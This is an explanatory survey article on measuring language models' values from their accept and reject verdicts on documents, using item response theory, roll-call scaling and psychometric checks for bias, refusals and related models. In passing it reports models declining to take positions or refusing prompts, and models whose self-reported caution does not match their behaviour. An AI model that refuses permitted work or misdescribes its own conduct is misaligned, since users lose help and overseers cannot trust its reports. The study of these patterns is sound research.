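# Inferring an AI system's value dimensions from its accept and reject judgments on documents

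## What it means to read values off accept and reject judgments

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, often have to judge texts, such as deciding whether a post breaks a forum's rules, whether a grant application goes forward, or whether to carry out a written request. When many models judge the same texts, their verdicts form a table of yes and no answers. Psychologists and political scientists have studied for about a century what such tables reveal about the respondents. They look for a few underlying scales on which the respondents differ and estimate each respondent's position on them. Researchers who apply these methods to language models hope that some of the scales will turn out to be values, such as how much weight a model gives to privacy relative to security.

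In the invented example below, four models each read five policy proposals and accept (1) or reject (0) every one.

| | Cameras in railway stations | Number-plate readers on main roads | Face recognition at stadiums | Police access to phone records without a warrant | Police access to private messages without a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
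| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The whole table is a judgment matrix. Each column is an item, here a proposal, and each row is a respondent. A respondent is whatever gives one row of answers, so it may be a model, an older version of that model, or one model under a fixed prompt, role or language.

No model accepts a proposal while rejecting one further to the left, so the ones form a staircase. Only six of the 32 possible sets of five yes-or-no answers fit this pattern. A single scale would explain it. If each model has a place on a line from least to most tolerant of surveillance, and each proposal has a point on that line where it becomes acceptable, then all twenty answers follow from nine numbers, one per model and one per proposal. The line is a latent dimension, an unobserved axis that a statistical procedure estimates from the matrix. A respondent's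 place on it is its position, usually written θ (theta). A proposal's point is its threshold, the position at which a respondent is as likely to accept as to reject.

Real tables have exceptions, so the procedures predict the probability of a yes rather than the answer itself. In *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook on evaluating AI systems, Truong and Koyejo (2025) simulate the answers of 50 models to 200 questions and sort the rows and columns by their totals. The sorted table shows a rough diagonal pattern, but they note that real data won't necessarily show one.

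The invented table would be weak evidence even if it were real. If fair coin tosses decided every model's answer to every proposal, about 4 percent of the resulting tables would sort into a perfect staircase. All four models agree on the outer columns, so those columns don't separate them. Every proposal would also increase surveillance, so a model that tends to say yes would land at the same end of the line as a model that favors surveillance. A habit of answering yes or no regardless of what the item says is called a response tendency. Including some proposals to reduce surveillance would help distinguish these two models.

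### Two readings of "value"

On the modest reading, a value is only a stable pattern of choices. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) take this view in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, where they place 43 models on the same scales as American legislators, judges and voters. They use "LLM ideology" as shorthand for regularities in the positions a model expresses, and make no claim about beliefs or mental states. They point out that political scientists do the same with legislators, for whom they have a record of votes but not of convictions. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) define their terms in much the same way in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to language models.

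On this reading, a value belongs to a row of the matrix, and one model can supply many rows. Aldahoul and colleagues told their models to answer as a voter, a Supreme Court justice or a member of the House of Representatives, and they describe the resulting positions as tied to those roles. In their view, a language model has a response pattern for each combination of role, instructions and settings, rather than a single ideology.

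The stronger reading treats a value as a disposition that causes the choices. The tendency to decline dangerous requests is a plausible candidate, because developers train models to refuse and that training could have created a real disposition that drives the answers. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) test whether it does.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, take an intermediate position. They credit a model with a belief when one inferred number predicts its answers to new questions. They study beliefs about facts, but the same standard applies to values. For each case, such as a patient who may have kidney disease, they ask the model 16 differently framed questions, infer the number from some of the answers and use it to predict the others. They also restrict the formula that links the number to the answers,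 so that for a yes-or-no decision the chance of acting can only move in one direction as the belief grows stronger. Without some such restriction, the test would be meaningless, because a flexible enough formula can encode any behavior in a single number.

If a value is a stable pattern in a model's judgments, finding one gives some reason to expect the same model, under the same prompt, to treat similar documents similarly. If it is a disposition that causes those judgments, we could also expect it to show up in other tasks, and expect verdicts on many documents to shift if further training changed it.

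### Borsboom's condition

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) take the causal reading in *The concept of validity*: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the outcomes. For the answers in the invented table to measure tolerance of surveillance, the four models must really differ in that tolerance, and the difference must cause their answers to differ. A correlation between the scores and some other measure of surveillance attitudes would not be enough. Truong and Koyejo draw a comparison with a thermometer, which people trust because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. A similar explanation for a verdict on a proposal would have to involve the model's training and internal computation.

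A well-fitting statistical model does not supply that story. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) recall a demonstration in which people tossed coins and a researcher treated the outcomes as answers to a test. The data perfectly fit the Rasch model, the simplest of the standard models for test answers. This is because the model can place every tosser at the same position and every coin at the same threshold, which gives each answer a 50% chance. Borsboom and colleagues also note that different hidden structures can produce the same averages and correlations, so these statistics alone cannot distinguish two continuous dimensions from a sorting of respondents into three types. That ambiguity seems especially awkward for language models, which come in families from a handful of developers.

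Borsboom (2006) objected to a related habit in personality research. Researchers extracted five principal components, which are weighted summaries of many answers, and then described them as biologically based tendencies with causal powers, although a summary of answers cannot by itself cause those answers.

The 2003 article argues that even where a causal claim holds, a standard latent variable model explains only differences between respondents. It may support the claim that Model A accepts more proposals than Model D because A stands higher on the scale. It does not show that A's position caused A to accept the fourth proposal, because A's position is a constant in the fitted model and so cannot vary with anything. To link differences between people to what happens within one person, one would have to ask the same person the same question repeatedly and erase their memory of it each time,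 which nobody can do.

With language models, researchers can almost routinely test some claims about judgments that remain speculative when the judge is a person. A fresh conversation, with any memory feature switched off, carries nothing over from the last one, so a researcher can show the same model the same document thirty times and count how often it accepts. A developer can also retrain the model and repeat the whole test.

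### Where the methods come from

The oldest source is the measurement of attitudes and abilities. As Truong and Koyejo recount, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed in 1927 how to place subjective quantities on a numerical scale using pairwise comparisons. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model of test answers, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. His model belongs to item response theory, a family of models that place people and questions on the same scale. These models can be applied to verdicts by replacing "correct" with "accept", which leaves the mathematics unchanged but means that neither end of the scale is better than the other.

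Political scientists have used a similar approach to study votes. In the 1980s, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, a procedure that places members of the US Congress on a map using their recorded votes, known as roll calls. The closer two members are on the map, the more similar their voting records (Voteview, *About the project*). *Patterns of Congressional Voting* (Poole and Rosenthal 1990) analyzed the record from 1789 to 1985 and found one predominant dimension, at times with a weaker second. In the modern era, positions were stable enough to allow short-run forecasts of votes under certain conditions.

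Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, made the connection between the two traditions explicit, as a few others had before them. In their model, a legislator prefers whichever outcome of a vote is nearer to his or her ideal point, subject to random error. This is equivalent to a standard item response model from educational testing. Test designers mostly want to know about the questions, while researchers who study Congress want to know about the legislators. Anyone who scales language models needs to know about both the documents and the models, because a language model's position means little without knowing which documents separate it from the others.

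The third source is the study of human values. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people how important different values were as guiding principles in their lives. He then mapped the values using multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of dissimilarities into a map. Values that people rate alike lie close together, and the values fall roughly into a circle. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) used the same technique to map 19 human value dimensions on a plane, based on embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent text. The points on these maps are values, whereas the points on a map of Congress are legislators. Comparing the columns of a judgment matrix gives a map of the documents, and comparing the rows gives a map of the models.

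### Why not simply ask

Models' self-reports have so far been a poor guide to their behavior, which is a reason to infer values from judgments even though asking a model how much it cares about privacy would take much less work. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too much, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The self-descriptions were consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' replies was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For caution, the trait that raters judged most reliably, the correlation was −0.14.

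Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. The predictions correlated with behavior at 0.04 when the models were given a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When the models saw those questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general", their predictions did just as well, at 0.28, so the answers probably reflect a general picture of AI assistants rather than the models' knowledge of themselves. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found an inconsistent relationship between self-ratings and behavior within individual models, and for several traits a higher self-rating went with less of the behavior.

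Blandfort and Pawar cite several studies in which stated preferences did predict behavior in specific settings. Smolin and Wilder found that the probability a capable model states about the case in front of it is a fairly good measure of the belief its other answers imply. I wouldn't treat this as a rule, but the problem with stated answers seems to come more from asking a model about itself than from asking it questions in general.

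Verdicts are useful evidence of a model's values because they are about the document itself. This advantage is smaller when the verdict is hypothetical. A model that refuses a request has actually refused it, but a model rarely votes on a bill as a pretend member of the House in ordinary use.

### Four questions, and the evidence there is

Whether the estimated positions deserve to be called values depends on four things, and the surveillance example can illustrate them all.

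One test is fit, which the researcher measures by hiding some cells of the matrix, estimating positions and thresholds from the rest, and comparing the predicted probabilities with the hidden answers. The usual error score is held-out log-loss, where lower is better.

The number of dimensions also matters. Some models might accept cameras everywhere but protect private messages, while others do the reverse. A single scale can't represent both groups accurately, because it combines two attitudes into one score.

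Comparing groups of models requires measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the latent dimension in the same way in every group. Suppose one developer has trained its models to be wary of biometric data. Those models might reject face recognition more often than other models with the same estimated position on the dimension. That item would then show differential item functioning, and a comparison between developers that relied on it could mislead.

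Finally, if Model A's position reflects something about A, it should predict A's behavior outside the test, for instance as an assistant in a police department. How well it does this is its predictive validity. Good internal statistics don't guarantee predictive validity. The five factors in Contreras's questionnaire replicated well but barely tracked behavior. Predictive validity also doesn't establish what a dimension is. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, in models of human preferences, a component that predicts choices well need not correspond to a stable value.

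As of December 2026, no published study appears to have worked through all four questions on a general collection of documents. The evidence comes from related kinds of judgment:

- votes on bills, court cases and survey questions, as in the work of Aldahoul and colleagues, along with parliamentary motions and referendum texts
- refusals of harmful requests, which Stewart and colleagues analyzed for 81 models and 398 requests
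- answers to value questionnaires
- judgments of short moral stories, such as the 116 that *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) put to models from several providers

Accept and reject judgments can reflect different things. A refusal may reflect a safety rule rather than an opinion about the text, and a vote cast in a role may reflect the model's idea of that role.

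Two recent papers use similar methods but measure something else. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) applies item response theory with documents as the respondents and grading criteria as the items, so it estimates positions for the documents. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) studies language models as graders, but its latent dimension is the quality of the graded output rather than the grader's values.

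## Collecting the judgments and choosing whose judgments to compare

The statistical analysis identifies groups of documents that the same models accept and the same models reject. Differences in the models' values would produce such groups, but always listing "accept" as the first option or including five near-copies of one model in the sample would also produce them. The analysis uses only zeros and ones and can't distinguish these causes, so researchers have to rule out the other explanations when they collect the data.

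### Documents, wording and roles

The choice of documents determines which dimensions can appear. A collection with nothing about animals can't show how models differ over animal welfare, and if half the documents are about policing, the first dimension will probably be about policing too. Each document also has to contain enough information to judge. Aldahoul and colleagues used 1,221 floor votes from Congress but left out committee and procedural votes, because a model would need much more context to vote on those consistently. A model without that context still answers, and if it approves whatever sounds routine, that habit becomes part of its measured position.

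One study tested how much the instruction matters by giving its models 92 survey questions on policy under a standard instruction ("Pretend you are a U.S. voter...") and five alternatives. It compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Average kappa was between 0.7 and 0.8 when "pretend" was replaced with "imagine", "state" or "indicate", and about 0.7 when the role-play was dropped. For a model that supports and opposes equally often, a kappa of 0.7 means that roughly 15 percent of its answers change with the wording, and researchers who use only one wording can't identify which ones.

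Agreement across the three rewordings varies widely by model, from 0.96 for GPT-4o to 0.47 for the small Llama 3.2 1B. The averages cover only the 33 of 43 models that took a side on at least half the questions under every wording. Including the other models lowers average agreement without the role-play to about 0.62.

Asking a model to answer "as an LLM" was the most disruptive change, because several models then declined to take a position. Phi 3.5 MoE gave usable support-or-oppose answers to 89 percent of the questions when the prompt assigned no role, but only 30 percent when the prompt addressed it as a language model. If a researcher counts those refusals as rejections, the first dimension may be willingness to express an opinion.

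The role a model is told to answer in can also change which differences between models are visible. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance in scores. It partly reflects how readily a model says that statements about feelings and bodily sensations describe it. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models could describe feelings and sensations without claiming to have them, and they disagreed less on many of the items behind that component.

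### The order of the options and the word "yes"

Some models tend to choose whichever option comes first. The base version of Mistral Nemo, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, answered "Support" to every question when that option came first and "Oppose" to every question when "Oppose" came first. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded it. If they had used only one order, it would have looked like the most consistent model in the sample.

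Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal this. For 31 mostly older models, they set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, to zero and asked the same questions several times. The median agreement between runs, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two sets of answers), was above 0.95. They then shuffled the options. They describe the results as largely consistent outside Llama 3.2 1B, but on votes from the 118th Congress some other models also changed their answers a great deal:

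| Model | Same order repeated | Order shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| GPT 3.5 Turbo | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek 2 Lite | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.63 | −0.10 |

A single model with a response habit, such as favoring one answer letter, can create a dimension. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice knowledge questions and recorded only whether each answer was right. The strongest pattern after overall skill grouped the questions by the letter of the correct answer. When Ali moved the options to new letters, the grouping followed the letters and barely depended on the questions themselves. Most of the effect came from Llama 3.2 1B, which chose "A" in 81 percent of its replies. The study tested factual knowledge rather than values, but a table of accept and reject judgments has the same form and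 is open to the same error.

Shuffling isn't enough when the options are "yes" and "no", because a model can favor one of the words. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier generation of models leaned toward "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the word from the opinion by asking both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" Let p₁ be the chance that a model endorses a course of action when endorsing it takes a "yes", and p₂ the chance when it takes a "no". Then

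stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1, and pull of the word = p₁ − p₂.

Suppose a model endorses an action 30 percent of the time in the first form and 90 percent in the second. Its stance is mildly favorable, at 0.2, and its pull is −0.6, toward "no". A study that used only the first form would record mostly rejections.

Huang ran this test, with further variations, on 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched off had a total pull of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6 Luna appeared to have almost no pull, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and balanced the letters, the order and the direction of the question, Luna still favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Averaging over shuffled options wouldn't remove this tendency.

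A model that switches abruptly from no to yes at its threshold can also seem immune to framing, because framing will change its answers only on documents close to that threshold. A check on clear-cut documents will miss this effect. One remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model transcribe it. In Huang's study, transcribers from two model families agreed on 99.3 percent of the cases both had scored, and the resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with ratings on a numerical scale.

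### Abstentions and refusals

Forcing a yes or no fills every cell of the table, but it records indifference as opinion. When 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026) could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", these answers made up between 48.2 and 100 percent of their stated preferences. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, a neutral option rarely shifted the balance of the remaining answers by more than five percentage points. The two results are compatible, since a model can abstain often and still lean the same way when it does answer. Researchers disagree about the general effect, though. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which forced choices drifted toward random answers and another in which cultural patterns grew stronger when the choice was no longer forced. Offering a neutral option and storing abstentions under their own code seems safer, because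 a researcher can drop them later but can't recover them from forced answers.

The meaning of a refusal depends on the document. Refusing a request is itself a reject judgment, but a model that declines to answer about a bill has voted neither for nor against it, and coding that refusal as 0 records caution as opposition. Leaving the cell blank can also distort the results, because refusals aren't spread evenly across models or sides of a topic. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), three models produced 84 percent of the 790 refusals. Every model that refused more than once did so more often on the con side of a topic than on the pro side, so dropping those cells would remove more opposition than support.

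Researchers have handled this in several ways:

- In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), they repeated a refused prompt up to five more times and excluded it only if every attempt failed. A model that refuses four times in five has about a 74 percent chance of answering within six independent attempts, and would then look as willing as one that answered at once. The study reports first-attempt refusal rates separately, which guards against that mistake.
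- In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), they kept only questions that all the models had answered. This makes the comparison fair but probably discards the most sensitive questions, where values may differ most.
- In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), they analyzed refusals as an outcome of their own, then repeated the main analysis with each refusal set to a fixed score. If the conclusions survive both treatments, the coding isn't producing them.

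### Repeated runs and graded scores

At temperature zero, a model gives its most probable answer nearly every time, so its verdict looks equally firm whether the probability of accepting is 51% or 99%. A kappa above 0.95 at temperature zero therefore shows that the procedure is repeatable, but shows little about how strongly the model favors its verdicts. For this reason, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used a positive temperature and four runs for each model and language.

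The model has to judge each document in a separate conversation. If it judges fifty in one conversation, its first verdicts can influence the rest and make the documents seem related. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests for this by having models answer the same 68 questionnaire items in one, three or twelve requests. Sharing a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, can cause a similar problem. Ali found strong false patterns within a single model when all the questions in a run shared a seed or the same worked examples.

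Some studies collect scores, such as 1 to 5, and convert them to accept or reject afterward. With a fixed cutoff, stricter raters reject more documents. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) examined ratings from 15 people who had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. Some were consistently harsh or lenient, and Rater 10 tended to stay in the middle of the scale. The paper used a statistical model that subtracts each rater's severity from the estimated quality of a summary. In a study of values, that correction could remove real differences, because an AI model that scores every surveillance proposal low may grade harshly or may oppose surveillance. Setting the cutoff at each AI model's own median has the same drawback, because every model then accepts about half the documents.

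Cutting scores into 0 and 1 also makes two documents that nearly every model accepts correlate more strongly with each other than with a document that few accept, even if one dimension explains all three. Ali simulated data that depended on only one skill and still found a second pattern larger than chance alone would produce.

### How reliable are models as judges?

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests graders with very small changes to the prompt. The researchers had seven models grade the same material under four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They fitted a separate graded response model, which extends item response theory to ordered scores, for each grader. The prompt versions were the items, and θ was the quality of the graded work.

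Their first measure, C_V, concerns consistency across prompts. For one version of the prompt, they take all the texts that received the same score, calculate the variance of their estimated quality, and average this over the scores. C_V is the standard deviation of that average across the four versions, divided by its mean. A value of 0 means that the scores sort the texts equally sharply under every version, and the researchers accept values up to 0.1. The second measure is marginal reliability,

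ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + average σ²),

where θ̂ is a text's estimated quality and σ² the uncertainty of that estimate. It is the share of the variation that reflects differences between texts rather than estimation error, and they require at least 0.7.

No grader met both standards on every criterion. Larger models were often more consistent on text. For the fluency of summaries, C_V was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. On images, all seven graders had high reliability (ρ from 0.80 to 0.96) but poor consistency (C_V from 0.16 to 1.32), so a high ρ doesn't guarantee that scores will stay similar after a trivial edit to the prompt.

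More detailed instructions usually made graders more consistent. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning helped some graders but made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria for judging dialogue.

Two of those five criteria required a yes-or-no verdict, and neither had high reliability. It was 0.34 to 0.53 for whether a reply was understandable and 0.70 to 0.73 for whether it was grounded in the given facts. For naturalness, reliability was 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale and 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale, with no consistent gain from using seven points. The researchers didn't try graded versions of the two yes-or-no criteria, but these results suggest that one binary verdict per document provides rather little information.

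### Why one model can't be scaled alone

That study could analyze each grader alone because its scale ranks the graded work. The model's own judgments aren't enough to place the model itself on a scale. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of accepting a document (the logarithm of the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting) equal θ − b, where θ is the model's position and b is the document's threshold. Suppose a model accepts a proposal in 90 of 100 fresh conversations, which gives log-odds of about 2.2. A position of 0 and a threshold of −2.2 fit this, but so do a position of 5 and a threshold of 2.8. More documents don't help, because each one adds another unknown threshold. With 100 documents, there are 100 differences but 101 unknowns, and adding the same number to the position and every threshold leaves all the predictions unchanged.

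Adding a second model lets researchers measure the gap between the two. If Model A's log-odds on the proposal are 2.2 and Model B's are 0.2, A is two units above B, whatever the threshold is. Each additional document gives another estimate of the same gap. The zero point is still arbitrary, so researchers fix it by convention, but that choice doesn't affect the distances between models.

Running one model many times doesn't supply the missing rows. If the model's chance of accepting each document stays fixed, the runs differ only by random variation, which is independent from one document to the next. Ali checked this in twelve sets of 30 to 100 independent runs and detected no shared pattern in any set, although the test could have missed a small cluster of related questions.

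The same problem arises if one group of models judges only bills and another judges only requests, because nothing links the two sets of thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish stress that raters need to rate some of the same items.

### Three ways to get more out of the table

The most direct solution is to compare many models. The dimensions then describe how the models in that sample differ, and a different sample may give different dimensions. Human judgments can also be added as rows. Aldahoul and colleagues put their models in the same table as 1,327 members of Congress, whose recorded votes strongly influence where each bill falls on the resulting scale. Even a single model could be placed on such a scale, but the scale would describe how humans disagree, and the placement assumes that each bill relates to the scale in the same way for models as for legislators.

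Researchers can also treat one model under many prompts, roles or versions as many respondents. When the prompts or roles vary, the dimensions describe how instructions change the model's judgments. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave models one-sentence identities before a questionnaire with 119 possible positions on human nature, knowledge and society. "You are a philosopher" changed few answers, while "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes" changed the most, and one model declined that role. Verdicts on documents may change less. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites findings that personas considerably change a model's answers about itself but have only a limited effect on how it labels outside texts.

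Rows made from personas are a poor substitute for rows from different people. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a model that predicted real people's answers from detailed descriptions of them recovered about 10 percent of the stable differences in how individuals respond to particular questions, while the same people's earlier answers recovered 58 percent. The prompt can also introduce the dimension that the analysis later finds. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) replayed 39,820 policy choices by 1,991 people in Chile through nine models, then ran three of them with and without each person's self-placement on a political scale. This comparison matters because a left-right dimension in the output may only repeat the left-right label in the prompt.

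When the rows are versions of one model, the dimensions describe what training changed. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after it was trained as an assistant. The trained version described the world as less good, less safe and less alive.

The last option works with a single model and drops the latent dimension altogether. A researcher measures features of each document, such as its length or whether it expands police powers, and uses regression to estimate how each feature changes the chance of acceptance. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, apply this idea to the gap between model graders and people. For yes-or-no ratings their equation is

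log-odds of a yes from the model = β × (human preference score) + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + ...,

where each x is a feature of the text and each γ shows how far that feature pushes the model's rating away from the human one. They can test whether any γ differs from zero. The results are easy to read, because the researcher names the features in advance, but the method can't discover a value that nobody thought to measure. If bills that expand police powers also tend to be long, it may struggle to separate the two effects as well.

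### Values that every respondent shares

All scaling methods work from differences between judgments. If every model rejects a document, its column is all zeros, so it has no variance and correlates with no other column. We can tell only that the document's threshold is above every model's position, not how far above. Researchers usually remove such columns before scaling, as Plisiecki and colleagues did with questionnaire items that every model answered identically.

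A dimensional analysis can miss many values because all the models in the sample share them. The eight models in the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues agreed on around half of the 119 worldview positions. For example, all of them favored cooperation and harmony with nature, and all described the sociopolitical order as unjust. A dimensional analysis of those models would have missed both views. Such an analysis would also miss a firm refusal to help with mass violence if every model in the sample had it, even though that may be the value a safety researcher most wants to confirm.

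Values that all the assistants share show up in the raw acceptance rates, and they can become a dimension if the sample also includes respondents who lack them, such as people or base models. On a second questionnaire, the eight models as a group rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than a sample of 5,171 people did. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, before assistant training, fell within the human range on three of those four scales.

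### Related models are not independent respondents

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and some descend from the same earlier model. On one set of tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. For two Llama models, one built on the other, the figure was 97 percent. Coming from the same company was associated with more agreement.

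Models with a common origin don't always resemble each other. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared models by the unusual answers they shared, and the nearest neighbor was a related model for 56 of 93 models, against 43 expected by chance. Plisiecki and colleagues found large gaps within companies. On their main component, where the 50 models ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34. A common origin still makes similar answers weaker evidence than they would be from unrelated respondents.

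Treating related models as independent makes estimates look too precise. If 40 models come from eight families of five, and the scores of family members have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information for estimating an average as 13 unrelated models. Near-copies can also produce a dimension of their own. After removing the effect of letter preferences, Ali still found a faint extra pattern among the 24 models. It disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives, but never when Ali removed five other models at random.

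The simplest precaution is to keep one model per family. Another is to give related rows less weight, as Contreras did with repeated runs of the same model, so that 25 models counted as 25 respondents however often each one answered. Sorting by company won't catch every connection, because developers also train models on the output of other companies' models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that models trained this way keep detectable traces of the models whose output they learned from. One method, PhyloLM, infers ancestry from behavior by treating a prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the reply as a variant of that gene. PhyloLM isn't a settled measure, because it and a newer method ranked pairs of models differently in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*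 (2026).

Models may not be independent respondents even if each comes from a different company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

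## Item response models: from yes and no to a position on a scale

An item response model allows for the exceptions in real tables by giving each document a curve that shows how the chance of acceptance changes with a respondent's position. Researchers fit the model by searching for the positions and curves that best account for the answers in the table.

### One curve for each document

The Rasch model, also known as the one-parameter logistic model, has the curve

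P(accept) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A respondent whose position θ is one unit above the document's threshold b accepts it 73 percent of the time. Every document has an equally steep curve, which is often unrealistic. A proposal on face recognition may split a group of models cleanly, while one on parking permits splits them almost at random. The two-parameter logistic model therefore adds a discrimination, a, for each document:

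P(accept) = σ(a(θ − b)).

If a document has a = 2 and b = 0.5, respondents at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 accept it with probabilities 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. With a = 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62, so a single verdict would be weak evidence about where a respondent stands.

The choice of formula also affects how answers are converted into positions. Under the Rasch model, two respondents who accept the same number of documents get the same position, whichever documents they accepted. Under the two-parameter model, each acceptance counts in proportion to the document's discrimination, so the respondent who accepted the documents with higher discrimination gets the higher position. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that the two-parameter model fitted better on all 53 sets of benchmark answers it examined. That result was expected, because the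 Rasch model is the special case in which all discriminations are equal. Testing whether the extra parameter improves predictions requires answers that were held back from the fitting.

Test designers usually require the discrimination a to be positive, since a better student shouldn't be less likely to answer correctly. For documents about values, a must be allowed to be negative. A proposal to remove cameras from stations should have a negative discrimination on a scale of tolerance for surveillance, because the most tolerant respondents reject it most often. Software written for ability tests may force a to stay positive. The estimate then ends up close to zero, which makes a very informative document look useless.

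Models used in testing often include a third parameter, c, the chance that a student with no knowledge guesses right. *Item Response Theory*, a review of the field by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), gives the formula as c + (1 − c)σ(aθ + d), where d = −ab. Because c is a property of the document, it can't account for differences in how readily respondents say yes. It works better to add one number per respondent inside the σ, which raises or lowers that respondent's acceptance of every document. This works well only if some proposals would increase surveillance and others would reduce it.

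*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a single verdict reveals about a respondent's position using Fisher information, a standard measure that equals a²P(1 − P) for the two-parameter model. For the document with a = 2, the information is 1 at the threshold, 0.42 one unit away and 0.07 two units away. The standard error of a position is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information across documents. Twenty-five such documents with thresholds at the respondent's position would give a standard error of 0.2, while twenty-five with thresholds two units away would give about 0.75. Even a long collection can therefore measure positions poorly if nearly every model accepts nearly every document.

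Hofmann and colleagues used this to shorten ability tests. They fitted two-parameter models to the answers of 102 language models and then held the curves fixed. To place a new language model, they repeatedly gave it the question that was most informative at its current estimated position. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this gave more valid and less noisy scores than random sampling with fifty times as many questions. The same procedure could place a new version of an assistant using a few dozen well-chosen documents, provided the documents relate to the scale in the same way for the new version as for the old ones.

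### Several dimensions

With more than one dimension, each respondent has several positions and each document has a discrimination for every dimension:

P(accept) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + ... + d).

Let θ₁ be tolerance of cameras in public places and θ₂ tolerance of police reading private messages. A bill that allows both might have a₁ = 1, a₂ = 2 and d = −1. A respondent at (1, 0) accepts it half the time, and so does a respondent at (−1, 1), who dislikes cameras but doesn't mind police reading messages. The threshold is now a line across the map, and everyone on it has an even chance of accepting the bill.

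In this formula, enthusiasm on one dimension makes up for reluctance on another. That seems reasonable for bills that bundle several measures. It fits refusals less well, since a model may refuse a request that breaks one safety rule even if the request is otherwise harmless. Wu, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference*, describe noncompensatory models for cases like this. In one simple version, the probability of acceptance is a product of separate curves, so a respondent with a 0.9 chance of meeting one requirement and a 0.1 chance of meeting the other accepts only 9 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues say that inferring the appropriate kind of model from the answers is an open problem.

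### Deriving the curve from a vote

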